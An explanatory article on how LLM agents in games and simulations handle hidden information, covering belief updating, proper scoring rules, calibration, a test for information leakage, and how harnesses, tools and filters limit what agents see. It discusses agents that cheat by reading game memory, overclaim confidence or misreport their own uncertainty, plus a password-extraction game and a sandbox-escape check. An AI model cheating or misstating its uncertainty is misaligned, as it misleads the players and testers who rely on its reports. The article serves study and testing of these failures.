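# How LLM agents in games and simulations handle hidden information and report uncertainty

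## Hidden state, observation and what an honest report would say

Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, act as opponents, teammates and narrators in games and stand in for people in research simulations. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work, which includes poker, auctions, multi-issue negotiations and a simulated community of 25 agents. An agent is a model together with the software that lets it act, called the harness. The model turns text into more text, and the harness controls what the model sees, what it remembers from one turn to the next and what it can do.

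In most of these settings, no participant sees everything. Some information is hidden, such as face-down cards, the position of an opponent behind a wall, or the highest price a buyer would pay. Someone who plays with or against an LLM agent therefore has reason to ask whether the agent really lacks the information that the rules deny it, and whether it describes its own uncertainty accurately. These two failures can occur separately. An opponent that reads the player's hand from the program's memory is cheating even if it claims to be unsure, and a teammate with no access to hidden information can still state guesses as facts.

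### States, observations and beliefs

The state of a game is a complete description of it at one moment: where each piece stands, who holds which card, and what the program has stored but not yet drawn on the screen. An observation is anything a participant receives about the state, such as a picture, a message or the result of a tool. A participant's observation history is everything they have received so far, and hidden state is the facts they have not received. Because these terms are relative to a participant, *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) gives each agent its own observation history. A game is partially observable when a participant's observation history is not enough to determine the state.

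Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be hiding in any of four rooms, A, B, C or D. The agent cannot see into the rooms, but it can listen. It hears a noise with probability 0.8 if the opponent is in room A, where the floor creaks, and with probability 0.2 if the opponent is in any other room. Suppose it hears a noise.

Of every 100 games that begin like this, the opponent is in A in 25, and the agent hears a noise in 20 of those. It also hears a noise in 15 of the other 75 games. The opponent is therefore in A in 20 of the 35 games with a noise, so the probability of A after a noise is 4/7, or about 57%, and each other room has a probability of 1/7. This probability distribution over the possible hidden states, given the observation history, is called the belief. The term doesn't imply that anyone is convinced of anything, since an observer could compute the belief without consulting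 the agent.

Researchers call the general form of such a problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it as a list of six things:

POMDP = (S, A, T, R, Ω, O)

S is the set of possible states and A the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, and R gives the reward. Ω is the set of possible observations, and O gives the probability of each observation, given the action and the state it led to. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the example, S is the set of four rooms, and 0.8 and 0.2 are probabilities given by O.

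Kaelbling and colleagues consider a robot lost in an office building where many corridors look alike. A robot that responds only to its latest observation does the same thing in every place that looks the same. They therefore divide the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief after each action and observation, and a policy, which chooses the next action from that belief. They illustrate the update with four squares in a row, one of them a goal that the robot would recognise. The robot starts with a probability of one third for each of the other squares. It tries to move east, but one time in ten it moves west instead. If it doesn't see the goal after one move, its probabilities for the three ordinary squares, from west to east, are 10%, 45% and 45%. If it still doesn't see the goal after a second, they are 10%, 16% and 74%. The belief shifts a good deal even though the robot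 has seen only blank squares, because not seeing the goal is also an observation. Likewise, in the four rooms, a turn of silence would lower the belief in A from 25% to about 8%.

If the opponent stays put, a noise and a silence, in either order, return the agent's belief in A to exactly 25%. If the silence came last, an agent that considered only the silence would say 8%. The agent therefore needs either the history or a belief that it has updated correctly all along. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) describes such a belief as a lossless summary of the history for choosing actions. If the opponent can move between turns, the agent must first spread its belief along the possible moves, then correct it for what it heard. This update is easy to get wrong, and Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) acknowledge that the algorithm in an earlier version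 of their paper, *Belief-State Engine*, left out the first step.

An ordinary LLM agent has no separate state estimator. *PABU* (2026) describes the standard design, in which the agent acts directly on the whole history, which the harness supplies as an ever longer prompt. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that two histories that support the same belief can produce different behaviour because their texts differ. "Noise, then silence" and "silence, then noise" both leave the probability of A at 25%, but a language model may lean towards A after one and away from it after the other. Chattopadhayay and Halder also list a failure that closely fits the example, in which the agent becomes far too confident in one hypothesis after a single informative observation.

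### Four replies and how to score them

After the noise, a human teammate asks where the opponent is. The agent could give four replies: "57% in A"; "certainly in A"; "I cannot know"; or the correct room, which it has read from the game's memory. "57% in A" gives the probability that the noise supports. "Certainly in A" presents a good guess as a fact and will be wrong in three games out of seven. "I cannot know" is reasonable if knowing means being certain, but it leaves out the evidence from the noise, which would help the teammate choose a door. The correct room is the most useful reply, but it is the only one that breaks the rules, because the agent got it by reading the game's memory.

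A scoring rule makes the comparison exact. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing about weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no question the Brier score is (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the thing is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. Now let p be the agent's real belief that the opponent is in A, and q the number it reports. The score it should expect is

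p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so an agent that wants a low score does best by reporting its true belief. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such rules encourage forecasters to be honest. The property does not guarantee that a language model will report what it believes, because the model may never have had an incentive to lower its Brier score.

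| Reply after a noise | Stated probability of A | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| "57% in A" | 4/7 | 0.245 |
| "I cannot know", read as an even spread | 1/4 | 0.348 |
| "Certainly in A" | 1 | 0.429 |
| Room read from game memory | 1 or 0, always correctly | 0 |

By this measure, overclaiming scores worse than giving an uninformative report, and cheating scores best. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the general result. Under a proper rule, the report with the lowest expected score is the distribution of the outcome conditional on the information the forecaster has. More information lowers that minimum. The Brier score can therefore rank agents that have the same information, but a good score does not by itself show that an agent reasoned well. Over many noisy turns, an agent that has only the noise to go on cannot average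 below 0.245, so a lower average suggests that it had other information.

Some plausible scoring rules don't give an honest report the best expected score. In *InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026), a chess variant without captures, the starting position is nearly the same as in the four rooms. The program places each king at random on one of four squares, and the players must keep guessing where the other's king is. Each guess is scored by the probability the player put on the true square. Murphy chose this linear rule so that human players need not spread probabilities over the whole board every turn, reasoning that a diffuse guess and an all-or-nothing guess would have the same expected score. That is true when the candidate squares are equally likely, but not when the player thinks some are likelier than others. After a noise in the four rooms, an honest report would score 19/49 on average, about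 0.39, while "certainly in A" would score 0.57. Training on such a score would give an agent a reason to overclaim. *Scoring Rules*, an online text on forecasting, shows that Brier's rule for several outcomes fixes this by adding a quadratic penalty to the linear score, which discourages pushing a prediction all the way to 0 or 1.

All of this scoring depends on someone eventually learning the true room. Murphy measures the mismatch between beliefs and the full hidden state, and also between beliefs and only the events a player sees. He notes that the second mismatch can never exceed the first. A human player who judges an agent by what later appears on screen may therefore miss errors that checking the game's records would reveal.

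### Calibration, faithfulness and truth

People use "honest" for several properties of a report, which can have one without the others. An agent's reports are calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the stated things turn out to be true, so things it gives a 57% chance should be true 57% of the time. A report is faithful if it matches the uncertainty in the model's own representations or behaviour, whether or not that uncertainty is well founded. A report is truthful if what it asserts is true. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes factual accuracy, which requires a match with the external world, from faithful uncertainty, which requires a match with the model's internal state.

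An agent's reports can be calibrated without being faithful to the beliefs it acts on. Suppose an agent habitually prints "57%" after every noise, and A turns out to be true 57% of the time, so the reports are calibrated. If the agent also plays as though A were settled and accepts bets that risk 19 to win 1 on A, it is acting on a probability of 95%, not the 57% it reports.

An agent can also report its confidence faithfully and still be badly calibrated. One that treats any noise as near proof may say "95% in A" and play accordingly. Yona and colleagues call the errors a model makes when it is genuinely confident "honest mistakes", and they expect only better knowledge to remove them. Here the agent would need to learn how often the other floors creak.

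Whether a report is true is also separate from whether it reflects the agent's confidence. An agent whose internal confidence is evenly divided between rooms may say the opponent is "certainly in A", and if the opponent happens to be there, the claim about the room is true by luck. A report of "57% in A" remains sound even if the opponent walks out of C, because a single outcome cannot refute a probability.

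Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help separate right answers from wrong ones. In the four rooms, an agent that ignores all sounds and always says "25% in A" is calibrated over the full run of turns, but it is far off on the turns with a noise, where the true figure is 57%. A claim of calibration therefore means little without the set of cases used to compute it. The Brier score, where lower is better, does distinguish this agent from one that reports its belief. Averaged over all turns, the agent that ignores sounds scores 0.188 and the agent that reports its belief scores 0.132.

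Measuring faithfulness requires an estimate of the model's internal confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) takes each assertion in a response, finds the gap between how decisively the model words it and how confident the model is in it, and subtracts the average gap from 1. If an agent's internal confidence in A is 0.57 and it says "certainly in A", it scores 0.57. That score is poor because it is close to 0.5, which *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives as the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence.

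The internal figure is difficult to define. Yona and colleagues define a model's intrinsic uncertainty as how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. This works for factual questions, where a model that has forgotten a date will give different dates. It works less well for the four rooms, because a sensible agent asked for its best guess will name A every time. That would look like complete confidence, even though the agent correctly puts A at 57%. In games, it is better to ask the agent for a probability for each room, or to look at how much it is willing to bet.

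If an agent is asked where its opponent is and replies "I cannot know", the truth of that reply depends on what information the agent has. The reply is true, though unhelpful, if the agent has only heard a noise, but false if its prompt says which room the opponent is in. No one could tell these cases apart from the transcript of the conversation alone, so anyone checking the reply needs to know what information the harness supplied.

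### A test for leakage

Leakage is dependence of an agent's output on hidden state beyond what its permitted information explains. It can take the form of using the information, which is knowledge leakage, or of revealing it, which is disclosure leakage. The test for it is simple to state. Hold the permitted information fixed and change the hidden state; the distribution of outputs must not change. In symbols, for any permitted history h and any two states s and s′ that h leaves possible,

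P(output | h, s) = P(output | h, s′).

The condition is almost part of the definition of playing from a history. Chattopadhayay and Halder define an agent's policy as a function from histories to probabilities over actions, which does not take the state as an input. An agent that receives only the permitted history therefore meets the condition automatically.

To run the test on the four rooms, a tester freezes a game just after the noise, moves the opponent from A to C in the program's memory, and lets the agent answer many times from each version. Language models sample their words, so a difference between two single replies doesn't show a leak. The noise must be the same in both versions because in ordinary play it varies with the opponent's room, and the agent's answers properly vary with it. The permitted text must also be identical to the letter, because a model may respond to a change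 of wording or layout that carries no information. For the same reason, an agent that treats "noise, silence" differently from "silence, noise" has made an error of inference rather than leaked anything.

Where nobody can rerun the game, accuracy is a rougher check. An agent with only the noise to go on can't name the right room more than 57% of the time in the long run, so one that is right 90% of the time after a noise has another source of information. One correct guess shows nothing, but 20 guesses can be strong evidence, because an agent that always guessed A would get at least 18 right in only about one in 600 such series. The check would miss an agent that read the room from memory and deliberately answered wrongly in three games out of seven, because its accuracy would also be 57%. Moving the opponent would expose it, because its answers would change with the opponent's location.

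A pass shows only how the agent behaves. If an agent received the opponent's position but ignored it, its outputs would satisfy the equation as well as those of an agent that never received the position.

### Limits on knowing and limits on telling

The rules of a game can limit what an agent may know or what it may disclose. A rival searching the four rooms is limited in what it may know, so it should search like a player who has heard only a noise. A designer can impose this limit by withholding, which means leaving the room out of the agent's input, or by simulated ignorance, which means including the room but telling the agent to act as if the input did not contain it.

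A narrator who runs the game for a human player, by contrast, has to know the room, since the room determines how likely the noise is. But it should reveal the room only through the noise. The simple leakage test would fail every competent narrator, because a narrator's output ought to depend on the hidden state in this way. The tester must instead hold the noise fixed and check whether anything else in the narration varies with the room. If the narrator writes "a heavy thud" when the opponent is in A and "a faint sound" otherwise, an attentive player can do much better than 57%, even though the story never mentions a room. Moves can also disclose hidden information. In *InfoChess*, each player knows where its own king is and may use that freely, but must keep the other side from working it out. Murphy found that his scripted players held their opponents to lower scores when they moved their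 own king to wherever a trained predictor judged it least visible.

For an agent that assists a human player, a natural boundary is user-observable information, which is what the player could see or find out through their own interface. Privileged information is available to the simulator, a teacher model or the agent itself, but not to the participant whose view is being modelled. A user simulator, a model that plays the human user in a test or training environment, may have to act without knowing the correct solution and also withhold details of the user's situation until someone asks for them.

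The honest answer depends on the limit. Under withholding, "57% in A" can be faithful and well founded. A narrator under a disclosure limit should not say "I don't know", but it can truthfully say "I can't tell you that" without revealing the hidden information. Under simulated ignorance, the agent has the room in its input but says "57% in A" because it was instructed to. That answer accurately states what its character would believe but misreports the model's own uncertainty. A listener cannot tell which of the two the agent is reporting unless someone has specified whose belief is meant.

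### What the agent learned before the game

A language model may have been trained on strategy guides, forum posts and complete walkthroughs for a game. The general knowledge it gains from them is neither an observation made in the current game nor access to the current state.

A POMDP can still include general knowledge, through its transition rule, observation rule and starting belief. Kaelbling and colleagues separate the robot's knowledge of the map and of how the world works from its history of actions and observations. Suppose an agent has learned that players of this game choose room A 40% of the time and each other room 20%. After a noise, its belief in A should be 8/11, or about 73%, compared with 57% for a newcomer. The agent still passes the leakage test, because moving the opponent in this particular game doesn't change its answers. An experienced human would reason the same way.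 Murphy's predictors similarly learned where kings tend to go by training on the true king positions from 10,000 games, and in play they receive only the board as their own side sees it.

The comparison with an experienced human weakens as the game becomes more predictable. If a published adventure always puts its villain in the cellar, a model that has read the walkthrough can name the location without access to the game's state. If the villain is moved to the attic, the agent will still wrongly name the cellar, which shows that it is relying on the walkthrough. By the definition above, the agent has leaked nothing, but it has still spoiled the ending for a player who wanted to be surprised. Designers who want to prevent this need a separate measure, such as shuffling what the published version keeps fixed or telling the agent which outside knowledge it may use. The agent can help by stating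 its grounds, since "the villain is usually in the cellar in this game" and "I heard something in the cellar" give a teammate different reasons to go downstairs.

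## How game and simulation software limits what an agent sees

A designer can limit an agent's information at four places in the software between the game and the player. The observation channel sends the agent information about the game as a screen image, a filtered list of what its side can see, or the full contents of the game's memory. Tools are functions that a model can call to look up or change something, and each call returns a result. The harness assembles the model's next input and may shorten or drop older observations and messages. A filter can inspect the model's output before it reaches the game or the player.

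In the four-room example, a harness might omit the opponent's position from the observations, provide a tool for listening but not one for locating the opponent, keep the record of the noise after a silent turn, and block any message that names the right room. Blocking a message differs from the other limits because the model that wrote it still has the right room in its input.

Most public knowledge of these limits comes from the people who built them. Their descriptions show what the software is designed to let an agent see, but confirming that the code works as intended would require the leakage test.

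### Screen images, game interfaces and game memory

Arguments about what a game-playing program should see began before language-model agents. AlphaStar, a neural network from DeepMind, plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players direct armies and see enemy units only where their own units can see them. Players call the unseen area the fog of war. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar's observation as an overview map and a list of the units it can observe, with their attributes. Enemy units in the fog do not appear on the list.

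Human players also see only part of the map in detail on screen, so they must keep choosing where to look. AlphaStar's first version observed everything outside the fog at once, and in that form it beat two professional players, TLO and MaNa, in private matches. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) recounts that DeepMind then made the agent move a camera, as a human does, and that it lost a live match to MaNa. One match is weak evidence that the camera caused the loss, but Vinyals and colleagues found in their own comparisons that the camera view lowers performance.

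The camera version still differed from a human player in that it could target points outside the camera view more accurately than people can and select units anywhere on the map. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, Vinyals said that AlphaStar received only information that a human camera view could in principle supply, but he conceded that its perception is different because "it sees numbers". DeepMind (2019) quoted the professional player Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who is also a listed author of the AlphaStar paper, as calling the program's play "very fair".

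OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team game Dota 2, drew stronger objections. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) acknowledges that the program receives all its information at every step, while a human has to click through menus to find the same facts. The program could read the health and attack strength of every unit it could see, which a person would have to check one unit at a time. Canaan and colleagues cite a Motherboard article that called these advantages "basically cheating". They also cite the researcher Mike Cook, who liked the benchmark overall but noticed that the agents interrupted spells and coordinated abilities in ways that looked impossible for people, even though the agents had a reaction time of 200 milliseconds. OpenAI's developers replied that they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and that the differences did not seriously weaken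 the comparison with human players.

The developers and their critics used different standards of equal information. The developers considered a program and a person equally informed if the person could find out everything the program receives. The critics also counted the time and attention that finding out would take. If 30 units are in view and each click takes half a second, a human needs 15 seconds to collect what OpenAI Five receives in one step, and by then the early readings are out of date. The program therefore has a longer observation history at any moment and can form a better-founded belief, even though it receives no hidden state. Canaan and colleagues conclude that no completely fair comparison exists, and Vinyals and colleagues themselves write that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness for real-time matches between humans and computers.

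This kind of filtered interface keeps information from the agent only if its developers listed every field correctly, and a field that looks harmless can reveal what the filter was meant to hide. For example, an interface that hid an enemy's location but numbered all units in the order they were created would reveal how many the enemy had built. Developers can also choose not to apply the filter to some parts of a system. During training, but not during play, AlphaStar's developers gave the opponent's observations to the part of the system that estimates who is winning.

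A screen image removes the need for such a list, because the model receives only what the game draws. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the first version of SIMA, an agent that follows spoken-language instructions in commercial video games, looks at the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, without access to the game's underlying mechanics. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents its successor as a generalist agent for virtual worlds, with Google's Gemini language model at its core. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds*, SIMA 2 also works from on-screen visuals without direct access to internal game data. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still described SIMA as needing neither the game's source code nor a programming interface to it.

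Software that limits what an agent sees can give it roughly the information a player has, but the agent may still know less or more than the player. An agent that receives images without sound misses footsteps that a player can hear, while one that reads every number on a crowded display picks up more than most players would notice. The software also doesn't restrict what the model learned about the game in training.

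### Companions that share a player's game

A companion character needs to understand what the player is talking about to be a useful teammate. *F.A.C.U.L* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion for Tencent's shooter *Arena Breakout: Infinite* that takes spoken orders. A small language model breaks a simple order into an action and a target, and a larger one handles orders for which the small model has low confidence. A separate search then finds the target in the game's own data, which include each object's label, coordinates, orientation, size and nearby cover.

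Suppose the player orders the companion to go behind a red sofa on the first floor of a motel and find a cardboard box. The system finds the floor, uses the floor's coordinates to find the sofa, and then looks for a box near the sofa. It compares the player's words with the labels of all the entities in the scene, and ranks the candidates by how well they match and by their distance and direction from the player. This ranking doesn't account for whether the player can see the object. A box behind a closed door can be the nearest match, and a companion that walks straight to it reveals its location to the player. To limit the companion to what the player could see, the system would also have to check whether anyone on the team has a view of the object.

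Such a check would also make the companion less useful in one respect. If the player ordered it to search a place nobody had visited yet, it would have to look around instead of going directly to the right spot. That would be a fault only if the player wanted a guide rather than a teammate.

*Emotion-Aware and Context-Grounded Dialogue Agents for Personalized Video Game Interactions* (Adjeisah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatNPC, a talking companion built with Sony Interactive Entertainment. The harness gives the model the player's spoken line, estimated emotion, health and level, along with a label for the current situation and memories of earlier events. A template adds the storyline, the objectives and a set of hints. In one dataset sample, a player in a hangar mission remarks that a generator might make a useful distraction. The label places the player at the prompt for escaping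 the hangar, and the desired reply agrees that the generator could get them out alive. This reply is only encouragement if the prompt is on the player's screen, but if the label comes from the game's records, the reply confirms a guess that the player had no other way to check.

Companions Online's *AI companions* introduces an online game in which language models play alongside people. It says that a model player uses exactly the same actions as a human, but this claim does not cover what the player sees. The model receives a text description centred on its own character, with a map about 17 tiles on a side, lists of nearby creatures and objects, and recent events. The harness shortens long lists, and the model can call query tools for the rest.

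Giving a model and human players the same actions does not guarantee that they see the same things. In the sample description in Companions Online, the character stands in the open at (65,65), north-west of a walled building. The text lists wood, rock, iron, hide, meat, fish and a campfire at coordinates behind the walls, and gives a fox's exact health, 10 out of 10. If the human version of the game draws the inside of buildings from above, as many games do, a person standing in the same place can also see the items behind the walls. If it hides interiors until someone enters, the model has an advantage at every house. Companions Online describes the model's view in detail but not the human's, so the claim of equal footing remains unproven for what the players see.

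### Tools as a limit on what a simulated person can know

Software can give an agent little information at the start and let it obtain more only by calling tools. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, uses this method to control a simulated user. In its telecom part, one language model plays a support agent and another plays a customer with a faulty phone. The paper describes this arrangement as a decentralised POMDP, which means that the two act on one shared state and each receives its own observations.

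The phone is a small program with 30 functions that the customer can use. Half of them read the phone's condition, and the other half change it. The support agent has its own functions for the company's customer records but cannot read the phone.

1. The benchmark switches the phone to airplane mode and dislodges its SIM card.
2. The customer's prompt gives a name, a phone number and a complaint that the phone has shown "No Service" for hours. It mentions neither fault.
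3. The agent asks whether airplane mode is on and whether there are signal bars. The customer calls a status function, which returns a short readable report, and passes on the answers.
4. The agent asks the customer to turn airplane mode off. The signal does not return.
5. The agent asks about the SIM card. The customer checks it, finds that the phone doesn't recognise it, and on the agent's advice takes it out and puts it back.
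6. The phone reports full signal, and the benchmark checks the program's state to confirm that service is connected.

The customer cannot reveal the cause at the start because the cause is not in its input, which is withholding in the strict sense. But the status report in step 3 also showed that the SIM card was invalid, and the customer did not mention this until the agent asked two turns later. After that report, the limit was on disclosure, and it came from a prompt telling the customer to reveal information gradually. The prompt also forbids the customer to invent the results of tool calls, since the software does not prevent a model from claiming to have checked a phone when it has not.

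In the retail part of the benchmark, a language model plays the customer, with no tools and the whole role in its prompt. One customer wants to know when an order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel an air purifier or, if that isn't possible, the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. The model has all of these fallback positions from its first turn and, unlike a real customer, has to be told not to mention them too soon.

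Barres and colleagues had two people read each conversation in a sample and mark the simulated customer's errors. An error was critical if it made the task impossible to complete, for example by contradicting the customer's goal.

| Domain | Conversations | With any error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, with phone tools | 50 | 8 (16%) | 3 (6%) |
| Retail, prompt only | 50 | 20 (40%) | 6 (12%) |
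| Airline, prompt only | 100 | 47 (47%) | 13 (13%) |

The paper attributes the improvement to the tools. The difference in total errors between telecom and retail is probably real, since a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than 2% of such comparisons. The difference in critical errors may be due to chance, because with 50 conversations in each domain, equal underlying rates would produce a gap of three or more about half the time. The table is also captioned as showing no critical errors for telecom, but it lists three.

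Even if the difference is real, the tools may not be the cause, because the two domains also differ in other ways. A telecom customer mostly does what the agent asks and reports what happens, while a retail customer must remember conditional preferences and apply them in the right order, which gives a model more ways to go wrong. A program also generates the telecom tasks and checks that each one has a solution. A stronger test would keep the same tasks and change only the source of the customer's information, for instance by moving the phone's condition into the prompt or giving retail customers an order page to look at. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tried their method in the retail and airline domains.

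The simulator also combines the two kinds of limit in one character. Some telecom tasks cast the customer as a retired librarian who doesn't understand technical terms such as "APN". The model playing her has no access to the phone's condition until it looks, but it is only pretending not to know what an APN is.

Even a low error rate would not show that a simulated customer behaves like a person. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customers on τ-bench, the earlier benchmark from which the retail and airline tasks come. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of tasks with real users, but between 82.4% and 84.4% when three leading commercial models played the user. Phan and colleagues attribute the gap to training that makes such models helpful and explicit, so that they volunteer what a real customer would leave vague. Simulators trained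 specifically for the role came within 10.3 percentage points of the result with real users, though Phan and colleagues were presenting a simulator of their own. The comparison shows that a simulated customer can follow its script and still reveal too much, but it did not include phone tools, so it does not show whether they would have narrowed the gap. Phan and colleagues also cite earlier work, *RealUserSim*, in which written instructions to behave in a certain way produced exaggerated behaviour that varied between models.

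Splitting the information between two parties makes the task harder for the support agent. Barres and colleagues reran the telecom tasks without the customer and gave the agent all the phone's functions. Success rose by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini, both 2025 models. In the example above, the agent working alone saw the airplane mode and the SIM fault in the same status report. Part of the gain must also come from not having to instruct anyone, and from a written summary of the problem that the agent received only in this version.

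Tools reliably limit what an agent sees only if the tools themselves are narrow. A function that reports signal strength can reveal little else, but one that runs code can reveal anything in the environment where it runs. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a set of puzzle-game benchmarks, ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in one harness with a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the model could write and run its own programs. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote maze solvers, combat rules and a script that compared its predictions with what it observed. The testers saw no evidence that it tried to break out of the sandbox. In a set-up like this, what the agent can learn about hidden state depends on whether the game's files can be reached from the sandbox, which readers can't tell from a list of the tools' names.

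### What the harness puts into each agent's memory

A language model has no memory between calls except the text or saved reasoning that the harness supplies, so the harness can give characters that run on the same model different pasts. Bicking, a programmer who built a text adventure called *Intra*, keeps a single log of everything that happens and filters it before each character's turn. A character receives only events from the room it was in. The filter can also hide a private conversation between two other characters, and it includes a character's thoughts only in that character's own input. Bicking writes that this lets the model take on a character's perspective "to some degree", and that characters who walk into a scene confused are often more fun.

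Similarly, in *Intra*, ordinary code, not the model, records which room the player is in and whether a door is locked. The prompt includes the rule for opening the first door only while the player is in the room with that door, so the model cannot hint at the rule when narrating another part of the game.

The guarantee holds as long as every event is labelled correctly. If the log records a whispered conversation as ordinary speech, everyone in the room receives it, and the mistake may be hard to spot because the characters will behave consistently with what they have read. The filter also doesn't limit what characters can infer from the events they are allowed to see. For example, a character who sees two others leave together and come back angry can infer that they quarrelled. The limit is weaker for human players, because *Intra* assembles its prompts in the player's browser, where the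 player can read them.

Other designers keep the agents' memories apart from the start. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents negotiate hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts, an arrangement they call AxA (agent to agent). The environment passes only ordinary messages between the two, so neither agent can access the other's tools, tool results, reasoning or goal description. A hotel's agent can look up rooms and prices, but the customer's agent learns of them only when the hotel's agent mentions them.

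The software withholds each agent's private information from the other agent, but the agent that has it could still disclose it. Each agent's prompt lists its own goals under a heading marked "DO NOT REVEAL", so their secrecy also depends on the agent following that instruction.

Giving agents separate memories did not stop them from confusing their roles either. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested for what they call echoing, in which an agent drops its role and takes on its partner's. In one hotel booking, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the kind of deal, and were almost identical at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Another model detected the echoing, and it agreed with human reviewers in 91.1% of a sample of 150 conversations. The rates do not measure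 how often an agent disclosed its private goals, but they show that an agent can lose track of whose interests it represents while its own prompt still states them.

### What the harness keeps

The harness can also limit an agent by not keeping a record of what it has already tried. ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark, consists of simple two-dimensional games whose rules and goals the player must work out by experimenting. The hidden state is mostly the rules, which stay the same throughout a game, so an agent that remembers its experiments should steadily learn more. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number human players needed.

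OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so poorly. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only its past moves and short notes about them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and replaced dropped history with a summary, a step it calls compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output text. OpenAI had an interest in this result because it sells the settings it advises developers to use.

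In September 2026, ARC Prize itself measured the effect by testing GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features, which for Astra were preserved reasoning and compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
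|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Headlines usually compare the best score on each harness, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. At equal effort settings, the gap ranges from about 36 to about 80 percentage points. ARC Prize says that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, so the difference must lie in what remains available to the agent later. The effort setting hardly affects scores with the Provider Adapter but affects them a great deal with the Standard harness, perhaps because a model that loses its reasoning has to reconstruct the game at every move. However, the harnesses differ in more than one way, so it is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the gain came from preserved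 reasoning and how much from compaction.

Comparisons between models are misleading if they ignore differences in the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

It is also harder to tell whether an agent's reports are honest when the harness drops part of the game history. Suppose a game showed an agent a blue key early on, and the harness has since dropped that part of the history. If a player asks about the key and the agent says it has seen none, the answer is false about the game so far but accurate about the agent's input. A tester therefore could not check the answer's honesty using only a record of what the game displayed. Checking is harder still with the Provider Adapter, because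 ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning it preserves. Under the Standard harness, a tester can read the notes that Astra carried forward, such as lists of objects, coordinates and planned moves.

### Filtering what comes out

The simplest way to limit output is to filter text by type. τ²-bench doesn't show the support agent anything the customer writes while operating the phone, and the AxA environment doesn't pass on an agent's reasoning. Software can enforce such a rule reliably because the rule depends only on which channel the text came from, not on what it means.

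Filtering by content is harder, because the filter has to recognise a secret in whatever form the model expresses it. Adjeisah and colleagues mention *Gandalf*, a game in which the player tries to trick a language model into exposing a password. A filter that blocks replies containing the password would miss it spelled backwards, described in a riddle or translated into French. In the four rooms, a filter that looks for "room A" would let through a reply that calls it "the one with the creaky floor".

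A filter can itself create a leak. Suppose it blocks any message that correctly names the opponent's room but lets wrong guesses through. A player can ask the agent to say that the opponent is in A, then in B, C and D. The blocked message identifies the room, and a belief of 57% becomes certainty. The filter fails the leakage test because its behaviour depends on the hidden state. To pass, it would have to block every statement about the opponent's room, true or false, which would also stop the agent from reporting the 57% belief that it is allowed to report.

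A filter on speech also does not limit what the agent does. An opponent that has read the player's position can walk to the right door without saying anything. Some systems restrict actions too. In Tencent's companion, the larger language model controls the companion by writing short programs from approved functions such as moving, attacking and opening a door. AlphaStar sent its commands through a layer that allowed at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. Such restrictions limit how much an agent can do and how fast, but a permitted move can still depend on information that the agent should not have.

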